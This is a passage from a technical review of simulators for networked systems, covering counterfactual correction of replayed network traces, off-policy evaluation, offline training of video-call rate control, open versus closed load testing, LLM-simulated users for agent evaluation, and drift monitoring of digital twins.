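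Comparing small and large chunks in ordinary logs would give the wrong F. Policies tend to choose small chunks on slow connections, so some of the connection's slowness would look like an effect of chunk size. Randomly assigning policies to viewers removes this bias, because every policy then runs under the same distribution of u.

In the simplest case, throughput is the hidden capacity multiplied by a number that depends only on the chunk size. Suppose one policy always requests small chunks and gets 2 Mbit/s on average, while another always requests large ones and gets 4 Mbit/s. The two groups of viewers have equally good connections on average, so the factor of two must come from the chunk size. A connection that gave a small chunk 2 Mbit/s would therefore have given a large one 4 Mbit/s, which is the correction the buffer example needed.

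Alomar and colleagues prove that a similar calculation works for more complicated policies under fairly demanding conditions. Each chunk must come with at least as many measurements as there are hidden factors, so throughput alone can identify only one factor. The number of sufficiently different policies must be at least the number of possible actions times the number of hidden factors. Six bitrates and one hidden factor therefore require six policies, but their experiments on Puffer's data used four for training. They found the exact calculation brittle when the data fit the assumed form only approximately.

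In practice they therefore train three neural networks instead, which gives up the guarantee:

1. An extractor takes the chosen action and the resulting throughput and produces an estimate û of the hidden conditions.
2. A predictor takes û, an action and the current state of the player and produces the download time and the next buffer level.
3. A discriminator takes û alone and predicts which policy the viewer had.

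If û still contains traces of the policy's choices, the discriminator can use them to do better than guessing. Alomar and colleagues train the extractor and predictor to minimise

prediction error − κ × discriminator error

where κ sets the balance between the two. The first term stops the extractor from producing a meaningless number, since û has to help predict what happened. The second rewards the extractor for making the discriminator fail. Training alternates between the two sides, with ten updates of the discriminator for each update of the others. This is called adversarial training.

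After training, the discriminator's predicted probabilities were almost the same whichever policy a viewer had, and they matched each policy's share of the data. This confirms that training removed the differences the discriminator could detect. Alomar and colleagues also tested the simulator on policies it had not trained on, because this result alone doesn't prove that û is the true capacity of the connection.

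### Accuracy on unseen policies

The evaluation used about ten months of Puffer's data from July 2020 to June 2021, covering more than 230,000 streams on connections below 6 Mbit/s. Each test left out all the data from one policy, either BBA or one of the two versions of BOLA, and simulated that policy on sessions that had used the other four. Because viewers were assigned to policies at random, those who had the omitted policy were comparable to the rest, and the simulated averages should match theirs. The test compares averages because nobody can observe how the same session would have gone with a different policy.

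Besides ordinary replay, the comparison included a neural network that Alomar and colleagues trained by standard supervised learning to predict the next buffer level from the recorded throughput and the chunk size. Supervised learning cannot correct the bias, because the training data only include throughput for the chunks that the old policy chose.

A second set of tests used a synthetic system in which a policy assigns jobs to eight servers of different speeds. The logs contain the time each job took on its server, but not the job's size or the server's speed. Ordinary replay does not work here because it would assume that a job that took 2 seconds on one server would also take 2 seconds on a server twice as fast. Because the system was a program, Alomar and colleagues could calculate the correct answer for every job.

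| Error in | CausalSim | Ordinary replay | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall rate, Puffer (range) | 2–28% | 49–68% | 29–187% |
| Job processing time, servers (median) | 24.4% | not applicable | 124.3% |
| Job latency including queueing, servers (median) | 27.0% | not applicable | 467.8% |

CausalSim was clearly the most accurate, but its 28% error is still too large for choosing between similar policies. For example, it ranked the two versions of BOLA in the wrong order. The absolute stall rates are also inflated by 26% to 31% for every policy, because Alomar and colleagues had to reconstruct stalls from logs that were slightly out of sync.

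The advantage over ordinary replay depended on how differently the policies behaved. In about 30% of the pairs of old and new policies, both policies chose similar bitrates. For these pairs, all three simulators predicted buffer levels well, and supervised learning was slightly ahead. This is consistent with the exogenous trace assumption doing little harm when the new policy would have made nearly the same requests as the old one. As in the queue example, a simulator that is accurate for small changes can still be badly wrong about a large one.

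### A good policy that replay rejected

BOLA1, the first version of BOLA, had stalled 82% more than BBA on slow connections on Puffer. Alomar and colleagues suspected that its two adjustable parameters were badly set. To look for better values, they used the recorded data to simulate more than 150 variants of BOLA1 and BBA in two days.

CausalSim predicted that a well-tuned BOLA1 could beat BBA on both stalls and picture quality, whereas ordinary replay predicted that every variant of BOLA1 would stall more than BBA. For the variant that Alomar and colleagues eventually chose, replay predicted 1.34 times as much stalling as BBA. When they deployed that variant on Puffer between August and December 2022, it stalled 0.7 times as much as BBA, with similar picture quality. Gelato later outperformed this retuned rule.

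Simulators can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. An operator who relied on ordinary replay would have rejected BOLA1 and probably never have discovered the mistake, as with the underrated actions that Parikh and colleagues describe.

CausalSim's prediction was closer but somewhat too favourable. It implied that the new variant would stall about 0.63 times as much as BBA. Picking the best of more than 150 simulated variants tends to produce this kind of overestimate. The difference may also come from the change in Puffer's audience since the recordings, or from the margin of error in the measured ratio. Alomar and colleagues could deploy only one variant because other researchers were using Puffer too. The test is good evidence that the correction can reverse a wrong conclusion, but one deployment can't establish how often it does.

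### What the correction still assumes

CausalSim fails when the policy changes the hidden conditions. Alomar and colleagues give the example of a policy that chooses routes through the Internet, since a new route has different links and competing traffic. They consider it reasonable to assume that this doesn't happen in video streaming, because a player can't change the speed of a link or the congestion control that other people use.

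A competing download's sending rate is harder to treat this way. In the 5G experiment by Wan and colleagues, the download took whatever capacity the player left, so the conditions for each chunk depended partly on the player's earlier requests. CausalSim calculates a chunk's throughput from the current action and the hidden conditions at that moment. It would probably miss the download's reaction to earlier requests, although Wan and colleagues did not test this.

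Another objection is to the need for randomised data, because assigning algorithms to viewers at random can make the service worse for some of them. *Veritas* (2022) raises this point and instead infers the hidden bandwidth from the throughput recorded in ordinary logs, using a model of how TCP turns bandwidth into throughput. As Alomar and colleagues note, this amounts to knowing F in advance, so an operator has to trust either the model of TCP or the random assignment. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) still uses randomised data, from two buffer-based algorithms. Its method relies on a one-to-one relation between hidden capacity and throughput for each bitrate, so that capacity can be calculated from bitrate and throughput.

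More recently, Sentosa and colleagues instead changed how mobile networks are recorded, using two phones at once, one flooding the network and the other sending light traffic. Their emulator starts each burst of packets at the light phone's speed, switches to the heavy phone's speed if the burst lasts long enough, and switches back after a pause. This reduced the error in page-loading times from 17.1% to 6.7%. The emulator also ranked bitrate algorithms in the same order as the live network during the first part of a 4K stream, which Mahimahi's replay did not do reliably.

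Two recordings cannot represent every reaction of a base station, so Wan and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the base station. Their model takes the amount of data waiting for each phone and the quality of each phone's signal, and predicts how the base station will divide its capacity over the next few milliseconds. The amount of waiting data is hidden inside the operator's equipment, so they had to infer it. For their own phones, they used the times at which packets left the server and reached the phone. For other people's phones, they picked up the base station's scheduling decisions with a radio receiver and trained another model to infer the traffic that caused them.

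Using data from 237 two-minute sessions between January and April 2026, they reduced the error in a video player's chosen bitrates from 7% to below 1%. They tested the system on only one operator's network, and another operator's base stations may well follow different rules. The approach could also reintroduce the original assumption. If the emulator replays other users' reconstructed traffic as a fixed recording, that traffic will not slow down when a new policy crowds it out.

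### Estimating a policy's value from logs alone

An operator who only wants to know a policy's average result may not need a simulator. Off-policy evaluation estimates that average from logged rewards that real users produced under the policy already in service. Alomar and colleagues distinguish this from their own task of predicting how a particular recorded session would have changed under a different policy.

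The basic method is importance weighting. It counts each logged decision more heavily if the new policy would make it more often than the old one did:

V = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)

Here n is the number of logged decisions, xᵢ is what the policy observed, aᵢ is the action it took and rᵢ is the reward that followed. The old policy took that action with probability μ, and the new policy would take it with probability π.

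Suppose the old policy chose a low bitrate 900 times out of 1,000, with an average reward of 1, and a high bitrate 100 times, with an average reward of 1.5. The new policy would choose the high bitrate 80% of the time. Each low-bitrate decision gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each high-bitrate decision gets a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8. The estimated average reward is (900 × 0.22 × 1 + 100 × 8 × 1.5)/1,000, or about 1.4. The 100 high-bitrate decisions contribute 1.2 of that because each counts eight times, so a few unusually high rewards among them could distort the estimate.

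The distortion gets much worse when decisions affect later rewards, because the weights of successive decisions must be multiplied. If the old policy chose between two bitrates with equal probability and the new one always picks the higher, on average only one in 1,024 logged runs of ten decisions matches the new policy, and that run gets a weight of 1,024.

The doubly robust estimator adds a model r̂ that predicts the reward of each action. The model may itself be a simulator, in which case the logs serve to correct it:

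V = (1/n) Σ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ)·r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ·(rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The first part is the model's estimate for the new policy, and the second corrects it using the model's errors on logged decisions. In the example, suppose the model correctly gives the low bitrate a reward of 1 but gives the high one 2, which is 0.5 too high. Its estimate for the new policy is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. The correction from the 100 high-bitrate decisions is 100 × 8 × (−0.5)/1,000 = −0.4, so the result is again 1.4. The method gets its name because the estimate is right on average if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are right.

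Neither method works if the old policy never took the new policy's actions. Suppose all 1,000 logged decisions were for the low bitrate. Each then has a weight of 0.2, and importance weighting gives an estimate of 0.2 because the high bitrate contributes nothing to the sum. The doubly robust estimate is 1.8, the model's uncorrected prediction, because the logs contain no high-bitrate decisions that could reveal its error. The true value is still 1.4. The average weight is a warning sign, because it should be about 1 and here it is 0.2.

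Many handwritten controllers have this problem because they always take the same action in the same situation. An operator can avoid it by adding a little randomness to the old policy and logging the probability of each action. The logs must also include everything that influenced the old policy's choices, or the weights will be wrong however much data is collected.

### Learning a new policy from an old one's logs

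In *Mowgli*, Agarwal, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a new policy on the logs of a single old one. Their task was rate control for video calls, which means choosing, about 20 times a second, how many bits the outgoing video may use. The old policy was Google Congestion Control (GCC), a widely used set of handwritten rules.

The researchers used logs because learning by trial and error on live calls disrupts them. When they trained a policy this way on a testbed, 62% of the calls during training had a lower average bitrate than with GCC, and 43% froze more.

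GCC's logs are useful because they contain suitable actions, which GCC tends to take too late. In one example GCC took 3 seconds to reduce its bitrate after the network slowed down, and in another it took 40 seconds to use extra capacity. To measure the possible gain from better timing, Agarwal and colleagues wrote a program that was given the network's capacity in advance but could use only the bitrates in each GCC log. It raised the average bitrate by 19% and reduced freezing by 80%.

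Mowgli has no such knowledge of the future. It trains one neural network, the critic, to predict the long-term reward of taking an action in a given situation, and another, the actor, to choose the action that the critic rates highest. The critic has to extrapolate for actions that GCC never took in a situation. Some of these estimates will be too high, and the actor will tend to choose those actions, much as training in a simulator favours actions whose rewards the simulator overestimates.

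Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the critic's training objective:

α × (average predicted reward of the actor's choices − average predicted reward of the logged actions)

Minimising this penalty lowers the critic's predictions for unfamiliar actions and raises them for familiar ones, so the actor departs from GCC only where the predicted gain is large enough. The critic also predicts a distribution of rewards instead of an average, because an action's result depends on what the network does next. Without the penalty, the 90th-percentile freeze rate was 11.3 times as high, and without the distribution it was 9.9 times as high. The stronger penalties tested cut freezing by more than half but lowered the bitrate by 35% and 72%.

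On emulated networks, Mowgli raised the bitrate by 15% to 39%, depending on the percentile, and reduced the 90th-percentile freeze rate from 7.1% to 2.9%. The policy that learned by trial and error reached 2.4%, but Agarwal and colleagues picked its best version using the test recordings, so its true freeze rate is probably a little higher.

Mowgli could do much worse on networks unlike those in its logs. On wired and 3G networks, a version trained on 4G and 5G logs had a median bitrate 46% lower than a version trained on wired and 3G logs, and a 75th-percentile freeze rate about 40 times as high. When the training and test networks were swapped, the median bitrate fell by only 1.8%. Training on both sets of logs gave good results on all these networks, so the remedy is broader data, if the operator has it.

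Agarwal and colleagues had no access to a commercial service, so they generated most of their "production" logs by running calls over Mahimahi. Mowgli needs no simulator for training, but its main results still depend on replayed recordings, which are biased on mobile networks. The researchers also trained it on eight hours of GCC calls from two American cities, then tested it on real 4G connections in those cities and two new ones. The bitrate rose in both pairs of cities. Freeze rates were statistically indistinguishable from GCC's, but each policy had only 120 one-way test calls per pair of cities, too few to confirm or rule out the large reduction seen in emulation.

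## Simulated users compared with real users

A corrected recording can show how a connection would have responded to a new policy, but not how users would have responded. Users may wait, click again or give up when a page is slow, and they may use a service more when it is fast. These reactions change how many requests a server receives and when, so every simulated throughput or latency figure depends on an assumption about how users behave.

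### Open and closed load

Engineers usually test a server with a load generator, a program that sends requests in place of users. Under an open load, requests arrive regardless of how long earlier replies take. Under a closed load, a fixed number of simulated users each send a request, wait for the reply, pause for a "think time" and then send another. N users with a reply time of T seconds and a think time of Z seconds together send N/(T + Z) requests a second.

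If 50 users each pause for 575 ms after a reply before sending their next request, and the server replies in 50 ms, together they send 80 requests a second. If replies slow to 200 ms, the same users send only about 65 a second, whereas an open load would stay at 80. A closed load therefore crudely imitates users who wait for replies and use a service more when it gets faster.

The difference is largest when the server can't keep up. If its capacity drops to 75 requests a second for ten minutes, an open load of 80 requests a second leaves 3,000 in the queue, and the newest will wait 40 seconds. Under the closed load, the queue can never exceed 50 requests, so no request waits longer than about 0.7 seconds.

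Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, measured this difference on a web server and on the database of an online bookshop, and simulated an auction site using a trace of its jobs. They adjusted the think time so that the server was equally busy under open and closed loads. On the web server and the database, mean response times were orders of magnitude lower under a closed load of 50 users than under the open load. Even with 1,000 users, the closed load gave much lower times when job sizes varied a lot. The gap was proportionally smaller over emulated long-distance connections, because network delay adds to the response time under both loads.

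They also compared scheduling policies, which decide the order in which a server handles requests. On the auction site, when the open load kept the server more than 70% busy, handling short jobs first cut the mean response time by more than a factor of ten compared with first come, first served. Under the closed load, it made little difference.

Little's law, a basic result about queues, explains why. If users have no think time, all N of them are always waiting for a reply, and

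N = X × T

where X is the number of requests completed per second. Reordering the queue doesn't change how much work a busy server completes in the long run, so X stays the same, and so must T. With 50 users and 100 completions a second, the mean response time is half a second under every ordering. An engineer who tests a scheduling policy under a closed load may therefore reject one that would help a great deal in service. The opposite mistake is to predict a large gain from an open load when the real users wait for each other's replies to clear.

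Real websites fall between open and closed loads. Schroeder and colleagues propose a partly open load, in which people arrive independently and, after each reply, either make another request with probability p or leave, so the average visit has 1/(1 − p) requests. The system behaves much like an open one when visits average up to about five requests, and like a closed one from about ten. By that rule, six of the ten websites whose logs they examined were close to open, two were close to closed and two were unclear. Most of the load generators they surveyed were closed.

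Even the partly open load leaves out impatience, since p is the same whether a reply took 50 ms or 30 seconds. Adding impatience requires knowing how delay changes behaviour, such as how many people retry in the earlier queue example. Viewing time on Puffer did not closely follow video quality, which suggests that the effect of delay won't always follow a simple rule.

### Delays that a load test never records

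A load generator that waits for each reply also distorts measured delays. While the server is frozen, the generator sends nothing, so it doesn't record the delays that other users would have experienced. Tene (2013), in *Coordinated Omission*, warned that this can often make percentile figures useless.

Suppose a ten-second test is meant to send one request every 10 ms. The server normally replies in 5 ms but freezes for one second in the middle. A generator that waits for each reply before sending the next request sends only one during the freeze, and its reply takes 1,000 ms. Independent users would have sent 100 requests during the freeze, with waits of 1,000 ms, 990 ms, 980 ms and so on down to 10 ms, assuming the server answers them all as soon as it recovers.

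| | Generator that waits | Independent users |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 901 | 1,000 |
| Median delay | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Mean delay | 6.1 ms | 55 ms |
| 99th percentile | 5 ms | 900 ms |

The generator accurately simulates a single program that sends one request at a time, because such a program has only one long delay, but it does not accurately simulate many independent users. The remedy is to send requests on schedule whatever the server is doing, and to measure each delay from the time the request was due.

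The mistake could easily mislead training. For example, a policy might save 2 ms per request by moving all its jobs at once, which freezes the service for a second. With the generator that waits, the recorded mean falls from 5 ms to about 4.1 ms, so training favours the move, even though the mean for independent users rises to about 53 ms.

Tene built the load-testing tool *wrk2* to fix the problem, and in his notes for it he calls such errors extremely common in load generators and monitoring code. *Coordinated Omission in NoSQL Database Benchmarking* reports that almost every new study in its field used the Yahoo! Cloud Serving Benchmark, and that researchers often overlooked what kind of load it generated.

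### Training on simulated shoppers

Load generators simulate when people send requests, but not how they react to the replies. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) models shoppers' reactions using logs from Taobao, one of the largest online shopping platforms. A policy trained on this model orders the products on each page of search results. The shopper then buys something, turns to the next page or leaves, and the policy earns a reward of 1 for a purchase. The reward does not depend on latency, but the work directly tests training on simulated users because the policy later served real ones.

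They used about 400 million records from shoppers who had received results from a random ranking policy. The simulator has two parts, both of which they trained adversarially, as Alomar and colleagues later did for network conditions:

- A customer generator produces shoppers with realistic features and search requests. Ordinary adversarial training produced mostly the commonest kinds of customer, so Shi and colleagues added terms that reward variety and keep the mix close to the real one.
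- A behaviour model decides what each shopper does. It earns a reward when a discriminator mistakes its simulated sessions for real ones. It trains alongside an imitation of the search engine, so that it learns to respond to more than one way of ranking.

Shi and colleagues noticed that the simulator was most accurate for policies similar to the one in the logs, so a powerful learning algorithm could easily exploit its errors. Laidlaw and colleagues later penalised departures from the old policy, but Shi and colleagues considered that policy unavailable in practice and used a cruder measure. Each of the policy's actions is a list of numbers that determines the ranking, and most actions in the logs had a small norm, or overall size. They therefore reduced the reward for larger ones:

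r′ = r / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

Here r is the original reward, ‖a‖ is the norm of the action, μ is the largest norm that is not penalised, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With the paper's values of ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, a purchase after an action of norm 0.01 receives the full reward of 1, and one after an action of norm 0.51 receives 0.67.

On the real site, the policy trained with this constraint always sold more, by both value and number of items, than the policy trained by the same algorithm without it. This is good evidence that the constraint limited exploitation of the simulator. Shi and colleagues don't give the two policies' simulated scores, though, so it's unclear how much of the sim-to-real gap the constraint removed. The constraint also doesn't account for an action's direction, so even a small action can be one that the simulator has never seen.

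They then compared the constrained policy, which was trained in the simulator, with two policies that had learned directly from the logs by imitating the rankings that came before purchases. Shoppers bought something on 10.1% of result pages with the constrained policy, against 9.6% and 9.8% with the other two, and revenue rose by more than 2%. Shi and colleagues give no margin of error for these rates, and neither of the other policies was Taobao's usual search engine. The experiment therefore shows that training on simulated shoppers can work, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned service.

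*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that the policy's actions do not affect what the simulated user does in the next round. The simulator's design supports at least part of this criticism. When a shopper leaves, the simulator draws the next customer and request from the same distribution, however bad the last results were. It can represent someone giving up on a page of results, but not someone who stops using the site.

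### People and language models on the same tasks

Researchers now often use large language models to play the user, mainly to test conversational AI agents. Comparisons of these simulated users with real ones measure whether the agent completed its task or how users rated it, not throughput or latency. They are still useful here because they test the same system with both real and simulated users.

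Two of them use τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as returning an order or changing a flight. The agent talks to a customer who has been given written instructions, and an automatic check compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the correct one.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some. Simulated customers tended to be polite and to give all the necessary details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Other researchers had trained four of the models to imitate people, and the agent succeeded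 less often with them than with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the four models' difficulty in following the instructions.

Simulation doesn't always overstate the agent's performance. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited nine groups of people, most with about 40 members, in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did 4 of 18 shopping tasks. The researchers chose the tasks to cover six levels of difficulty, from those the agent failed in all five simulated runs to those it always completed.

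With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39% of those where its simulated success rate was 60%. Across all levels of simulated success, the simulated and human rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The overall averages were much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% in simulation, because underestimates and overestimates partly cancelled out. The simulated average was 50% because equal numbers of tasks were chosen at each level.

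Some of the difference on the hardest tasks is probably luck. A task with a true success rate of 31% fails five times in a row about 16% of the time, so a few such tasks could have ended up in the "always fails" group. Such luck is a poor explanation for the shortfall at 60%, because the agent averaged about 68% in simulation across all 115 shopping tasks.

The simulated customers also matched speakers of Standard American English (an average difference of 11.7 points) better than speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points).

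Neither experiment can show whether simulated users would rank agents correctly, because the people in each interacted with only one agent. They were also paid to play a role, and a real customer who wants a refund may be more persistent or less patient.

### Right ranking, wrong numbers

Like other simulators, simulated users can rank policies correctly even when they get the success rates or latencies wrong, which is the main defence of using them. But users can react differently to different policies, so the simulation's error may be larger for one policy than for another. Suppose one agent needs every detail in the first message and succeeds with 90% of simulated users but 60% of people, while another asks for missing details and succeeds with 80% and 75%. The simulation would favour the first agent, although the second succeeds with more people. Schroeder and colleagues measured an error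 that differed between scheduling policies. First come, first served was far slower than handling short jobs first under the open load, but the two differed only slightly under the closed one.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that simulated users can stand in for real ones. It draws on 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine AI assistants for maths tutoring or for writing documents. A language model, GPT-4o, then both played the user and rated the assistants. When GPT-4o was given a profile of each user's habits or preferences, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These figures were calculated across 27 combinations of assistant and difficulty level or document type. Without the profiles, the correlations were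 only 0.61 and 0.55.

These figures may overstate how well the simulation ranks assistants. If real and simulated users both give lower ratings on hard problems, difficulty alone produces some correlation between their ratings. Dou and colleagues also used the same human ratings to choose the best type of profile, which favours whichever type happened to fit those ratings.

Other comparisons suggest that simulated users separate good systems from bad ones better than they separate systems of similar quality. In *GAUGE* (2026), the ranking of 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with an automatic measure of success, but the method could not reliably order agents of nearly equal quality. *AutoSim* (2026) compared its ranking of twelve search systems with one from the US standards institute NIST. The two rankings put about 83% of pairs in the same order (Kendall's τ of 0.66), but the 95% confidence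 interval for τ runs from 0.30 to 0.90. *AutoSim* also placed one strong system 10th in a list of 14, where NIST had it 3rd. Neither reference ranking came from real users' results.

A simulated user can also be biased towards one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, instructed simulated users to excuse a chosen agent's mistakes, which changed the agents' ranks. Three existing sets of quality checks, including the one from Dou and colleagues, failed to detect the bias. Comparing the results with a reference ranking did detect it, but an operator has such a ranking only after testing several agents with real users. Among six simulators, the one from Dou and colleagues came closest to the reference ranking, but another behaved more like real people. Evidently, a simulator's realism and its ability to rank agents correctly need to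 be tested separately.

Convincing evidence would come from running the same policies with simulated users and with real users assigned at random. The researchers would have to finalize the simulator before seeing the real results, and include enough policies to make a match by chance unlikely. A random guess puts three policies in the right order one time in six, but six policies only one time in 720. At least one policy should have been trained against the simulated users, because training exposes their weaknesses. To compare throughput and latency, the test must also let real users retry or leave, and should cover both quiet and busy periods.

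Such a test is expensive when two agents perform about equally well. If each succeeds about 64% of the time, 165 conversations per agent are enough to measure the difference between them to within about 10 percentage points, but narrowing that to 3 points takes roughly 2,000. Dou and colleagues report a cost of $5.33 to $6.50 per conversation with real people, so 2,000 conversations would cost between $11,000 and $13,000 per agent, compared with about $200 with simulated users.

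## Monitoring whether a simulator still matches its system

A test with real users or hardware shows how accurate a simulator was at the time. The system then changes as engineers install new software, traffic grows and equipment wears out. These changes, called drift, can make the simulator wrong even if its code stays the same. Operators who keep using it to train or approve policies therefore have to keep checking it.

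To check the simulator, the operator logs the real system's inputs and the policy's actions, replays both in the simulator, and compares the simulated results with the measured ones. If they differ by more than ordinary noise, the operator recalibrates the simulator, tests the new version and repeats the check. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how engineers keep digital twins accurate and finds that existing studies commonly replay logged actions in this way.

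### What to replay and what to compare

The replay has to use the actions that were actually taken, because otherwise a difference in results could come from the policy instead of the simulator. The choice of inputs also affects what the replay can test. In the earlier queue example, people send 80 requests a second and their retries bring the total to 84. If the operator replays all 84, a simulator that omits retries can still predict the delay correctly, because the retries are already in the log. The match shows that the simulator handles 84 requests a second correctly, but not whether it can predict how many retries a slower or faster policy would cause. Replaying only the 80 original requests would expose the omission, provided that the log marks which requests are retries.

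Comparing only the total reward is risky because errors in its parts can cancel out. A video simulator might overestimate both picture quality and stalling and still get the score about right. Comparing a single convenient quantity is no safer, as Liu and colleagues found with ping delays on the Atlas testbed. Intermediate quantities, such as queue length or the number of active users, help locate an error once the totals disagree.

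Averages can also hide large errors in the slowest requests. Suppose an operator replays 1,000 requests:

| | 950 ordinary requests | Slowest 50 requests | Average of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 40 ms each | 240 ms each | 50 ms |
| Real system | 30 ms each | 430 ms each | 50 ms |

The simulated and real averages are equal, but the simulator slightly overestimates the response times of ordinary requests and greatly underestimates those of the slowest 5%, perhaps because it omits another job that occasionally takes over the machine. A policy that has to keep the slowest 5% below 300 ms would therefore meet the limit in simulation but not in service. Comparing the slowest 5% separately reveals the error, though that figure comes from only 50 requests, so it is noisier and needs a longer log.

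### The loop on a model crane

*Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) tested the whole loop, including the repair, on a laboratory model of a harbour crane. The simulator calculates how the crane's cart moves and how the container swings beneath it. After each move, a program compared the measured position, speed and swing angle with the simulated ones, using five measures of error. The alarm threshold for each measure was its highest value in ten normal moves.

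To imitate worn bearings, which slow the cart down, they first tried tightening the cart's screws, but the screws were hard to return to exactly their original position. So they left the crane unchanged and raised the maximum speed in the simulator by 2% to 20%, with ten moves at each setting. The table gives the smallest error in maximum speed that three of the measures detected.

| Measure of error | Position | Speed | Swing angle |
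|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative error | 2% | 5% | not reliable |
| Root-mean-square error | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Mean difference, relative to the spread of repeated simulations | 10% | 10% | about 20% |

The other two measures did worse. One stayed near or below its threshold even for large errors. The other, the largest relative error during a move, reacted only to large errors and not at all for position. All five had worked in an earlier test that Mertens and Denil ran entirely in simulation, with an incorrect rope length as the fault. They conclude that a simulation study poorly predicts which measures will work on real equipment. However, the two tests used different faults, and raising the simulated speed also changed the path the controller planned, which may have affected the results.

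For the repair, they searched for the maximum speed that best reproduced the logged movements. Over the 50 faulty moves, the estimates averaged 0.294 metres per second, about 4% above the measured 0.282. Starting the search from a 10% lower guess brought the average to 0.279, about 1% too low. An operator would normally use only the move that set off the alarm, so a single repair would be less accurate than these averages suggest. The first set of estimates had a standard deviation of 0.024, more than 8% of the measured speed.

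External interference would make the diagnosis harder. Mertens and Denil note that outdoors, a gust of wind could push the container and set off the alarm, and their method could not identify the wind as the cause. Adjusting the maximum speed after every gust would make the simulator less accurate. A phone network operator has the same problem when a neighbouring transmitter causes brief interference.

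### Why repeated checks need drift detection

Setting the threshold at the highest of ten normal values produces many false alarms. If normal moves are alike and independent, the next move's value has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all of the previous ten. A crane that makes 200 moves a day would produce about 18 false alarms a day for each combination of measure and quantity, and this crane had 15 combinations. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss smaller faults.

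Chen and colleagues argue that operators should not rely only on repeated validation scores, for several reasons:

- A small prediction error does not guarantee good decisions, and a large one does not always spoil them, so any fixed threshold is hard to justify. The normal size of the error may also change with operating conditions or after an update.
- Successive measurements from a running system resemble each other, but the usual ways of setting thresholds often assume that they are independent or that conditions are stable.
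- Frequent checks react to passing disturbances, while averaging over long periods can hide the early signs of a lasting change.
- The correct answer may not be available while the system is running.

Formal drift detection instead accumulates evidence over many observations. Some detectors track prediction errors, which takes little computation, but they may detect drift only after the simulator has become inaccurate. Others compare the distributions of recent and older data and can detect drift earlier, though they may need a lot of data. A third kind measures how strongly new observations would change each parameter of a learned model, which can also show which part of the model has become inaccurate.

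A detected change doesn't prove that the simulator is no longer good enough, so Chen and colleagues recommend validating it again before deciding whether to adapt it. They also warn against putting an adapted model straight into service. They describe a system that keeps the old model running while a copy learns from new data. The copy replaces the old model only after it passes tests on newer data. This resembles the shadow running and staged release of policies, but it tests the model of the system instead of a policy.

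### Detecting a change in traffic

In *Towards a Robust Transport Network With Self-adaptive Network Digital Twin*, Modesto, Borges and colleagues (2025) describe a twin that uses a neural network to predict the delay of each traffic flow through a network. The true delays are not readily available during operation, so they built a detector that tracks the average traffic rate and triggers retraining when the distribution of that rate changes.

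They tested the twin on three emulated networks and changed the generated traffic three times, the last time by switching to a protocol without congestion control and overloading the network. They measured the twin's error in decibels, where 0 dB means errors about as large as the delays and −20 dB means errors of about 10%. Their target was below −10 dB.

| Network | Twin | After change 1 | After change 2 | After change 3 |
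|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-Crosshaul | Not retrained | −10.84 | −5.42 | 7.78 |
| | Retrained | −14.47 | −11.22 | 1.43 |
| Germany | Not retrained | −12.11 | −1.50 | 25.10 |
| | Retrained | −20.10 | −14.85 | −5.73 |
| PASSION | Not retrained | −6.62 | 0.47 | 38.70 |
| | Retrained | −19.17 | −8.04 | 5.83 |

Retraining reduced the error every time, but the retrained twin still missed the target in four of the nine cases, including all three where the network was overloaded. After the first change, the old twin still met the target on two of the three networks, which also supports the review's warning about detected drift. The comparison of daily and older versions of Fugu showed that retraining can be unnecessary even on a busy service.

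The results probably overstate how well the method works. Modesto and colleagues had already collected and labelled training data for each kind of traffic, whereas a real operator would have to gather it after the change. They also chose the detector's time windows by trial on these networks. The windows were just under two hours long, and shorter ones gave more false alarms. A detector that tracks only the traffic rate would also miss a fault that slows the network without changing that rate.

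They also used the twin to predict which flows would exceed their permitted delay. Of 25,100 flows, 536 did. The twin misclassified 7,744 flows without retraining and 3,333 with it, but a rule that never predicted a violation would have misclassified only 536. A twin's average error can therefore fall substantially while the twin still predicts rare, long delays poorly.

### The same mismatch can have several causes

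Once an operator has confirmed a mismatch, they can usually adjust a setting in the simulator, add a correction to its output, or retrain it if it is a learned model. Chen and colleagues point out that any of these repairs may fit the same mismatch, and that operating data alone may not show which is right.

The queue example makes the danger clear. With a capacity of 100 requests a second and 80 arrivals, the simulator predicts a mean delay of 50 ms. Suppose the real delay is 100 ms. One explanation is that another job has reduced the capacity to 90, since 1/(90 − 80) is 0.1 seconds. Another is that a slow network link adds a fixed 50 ms. Both repairs make the simulator match perfectly, but they give different predictions for a busier server:

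| Arrivals per second | Delay if capacity is 90 | Delay with a fixed extra 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 ms | 100 ms |
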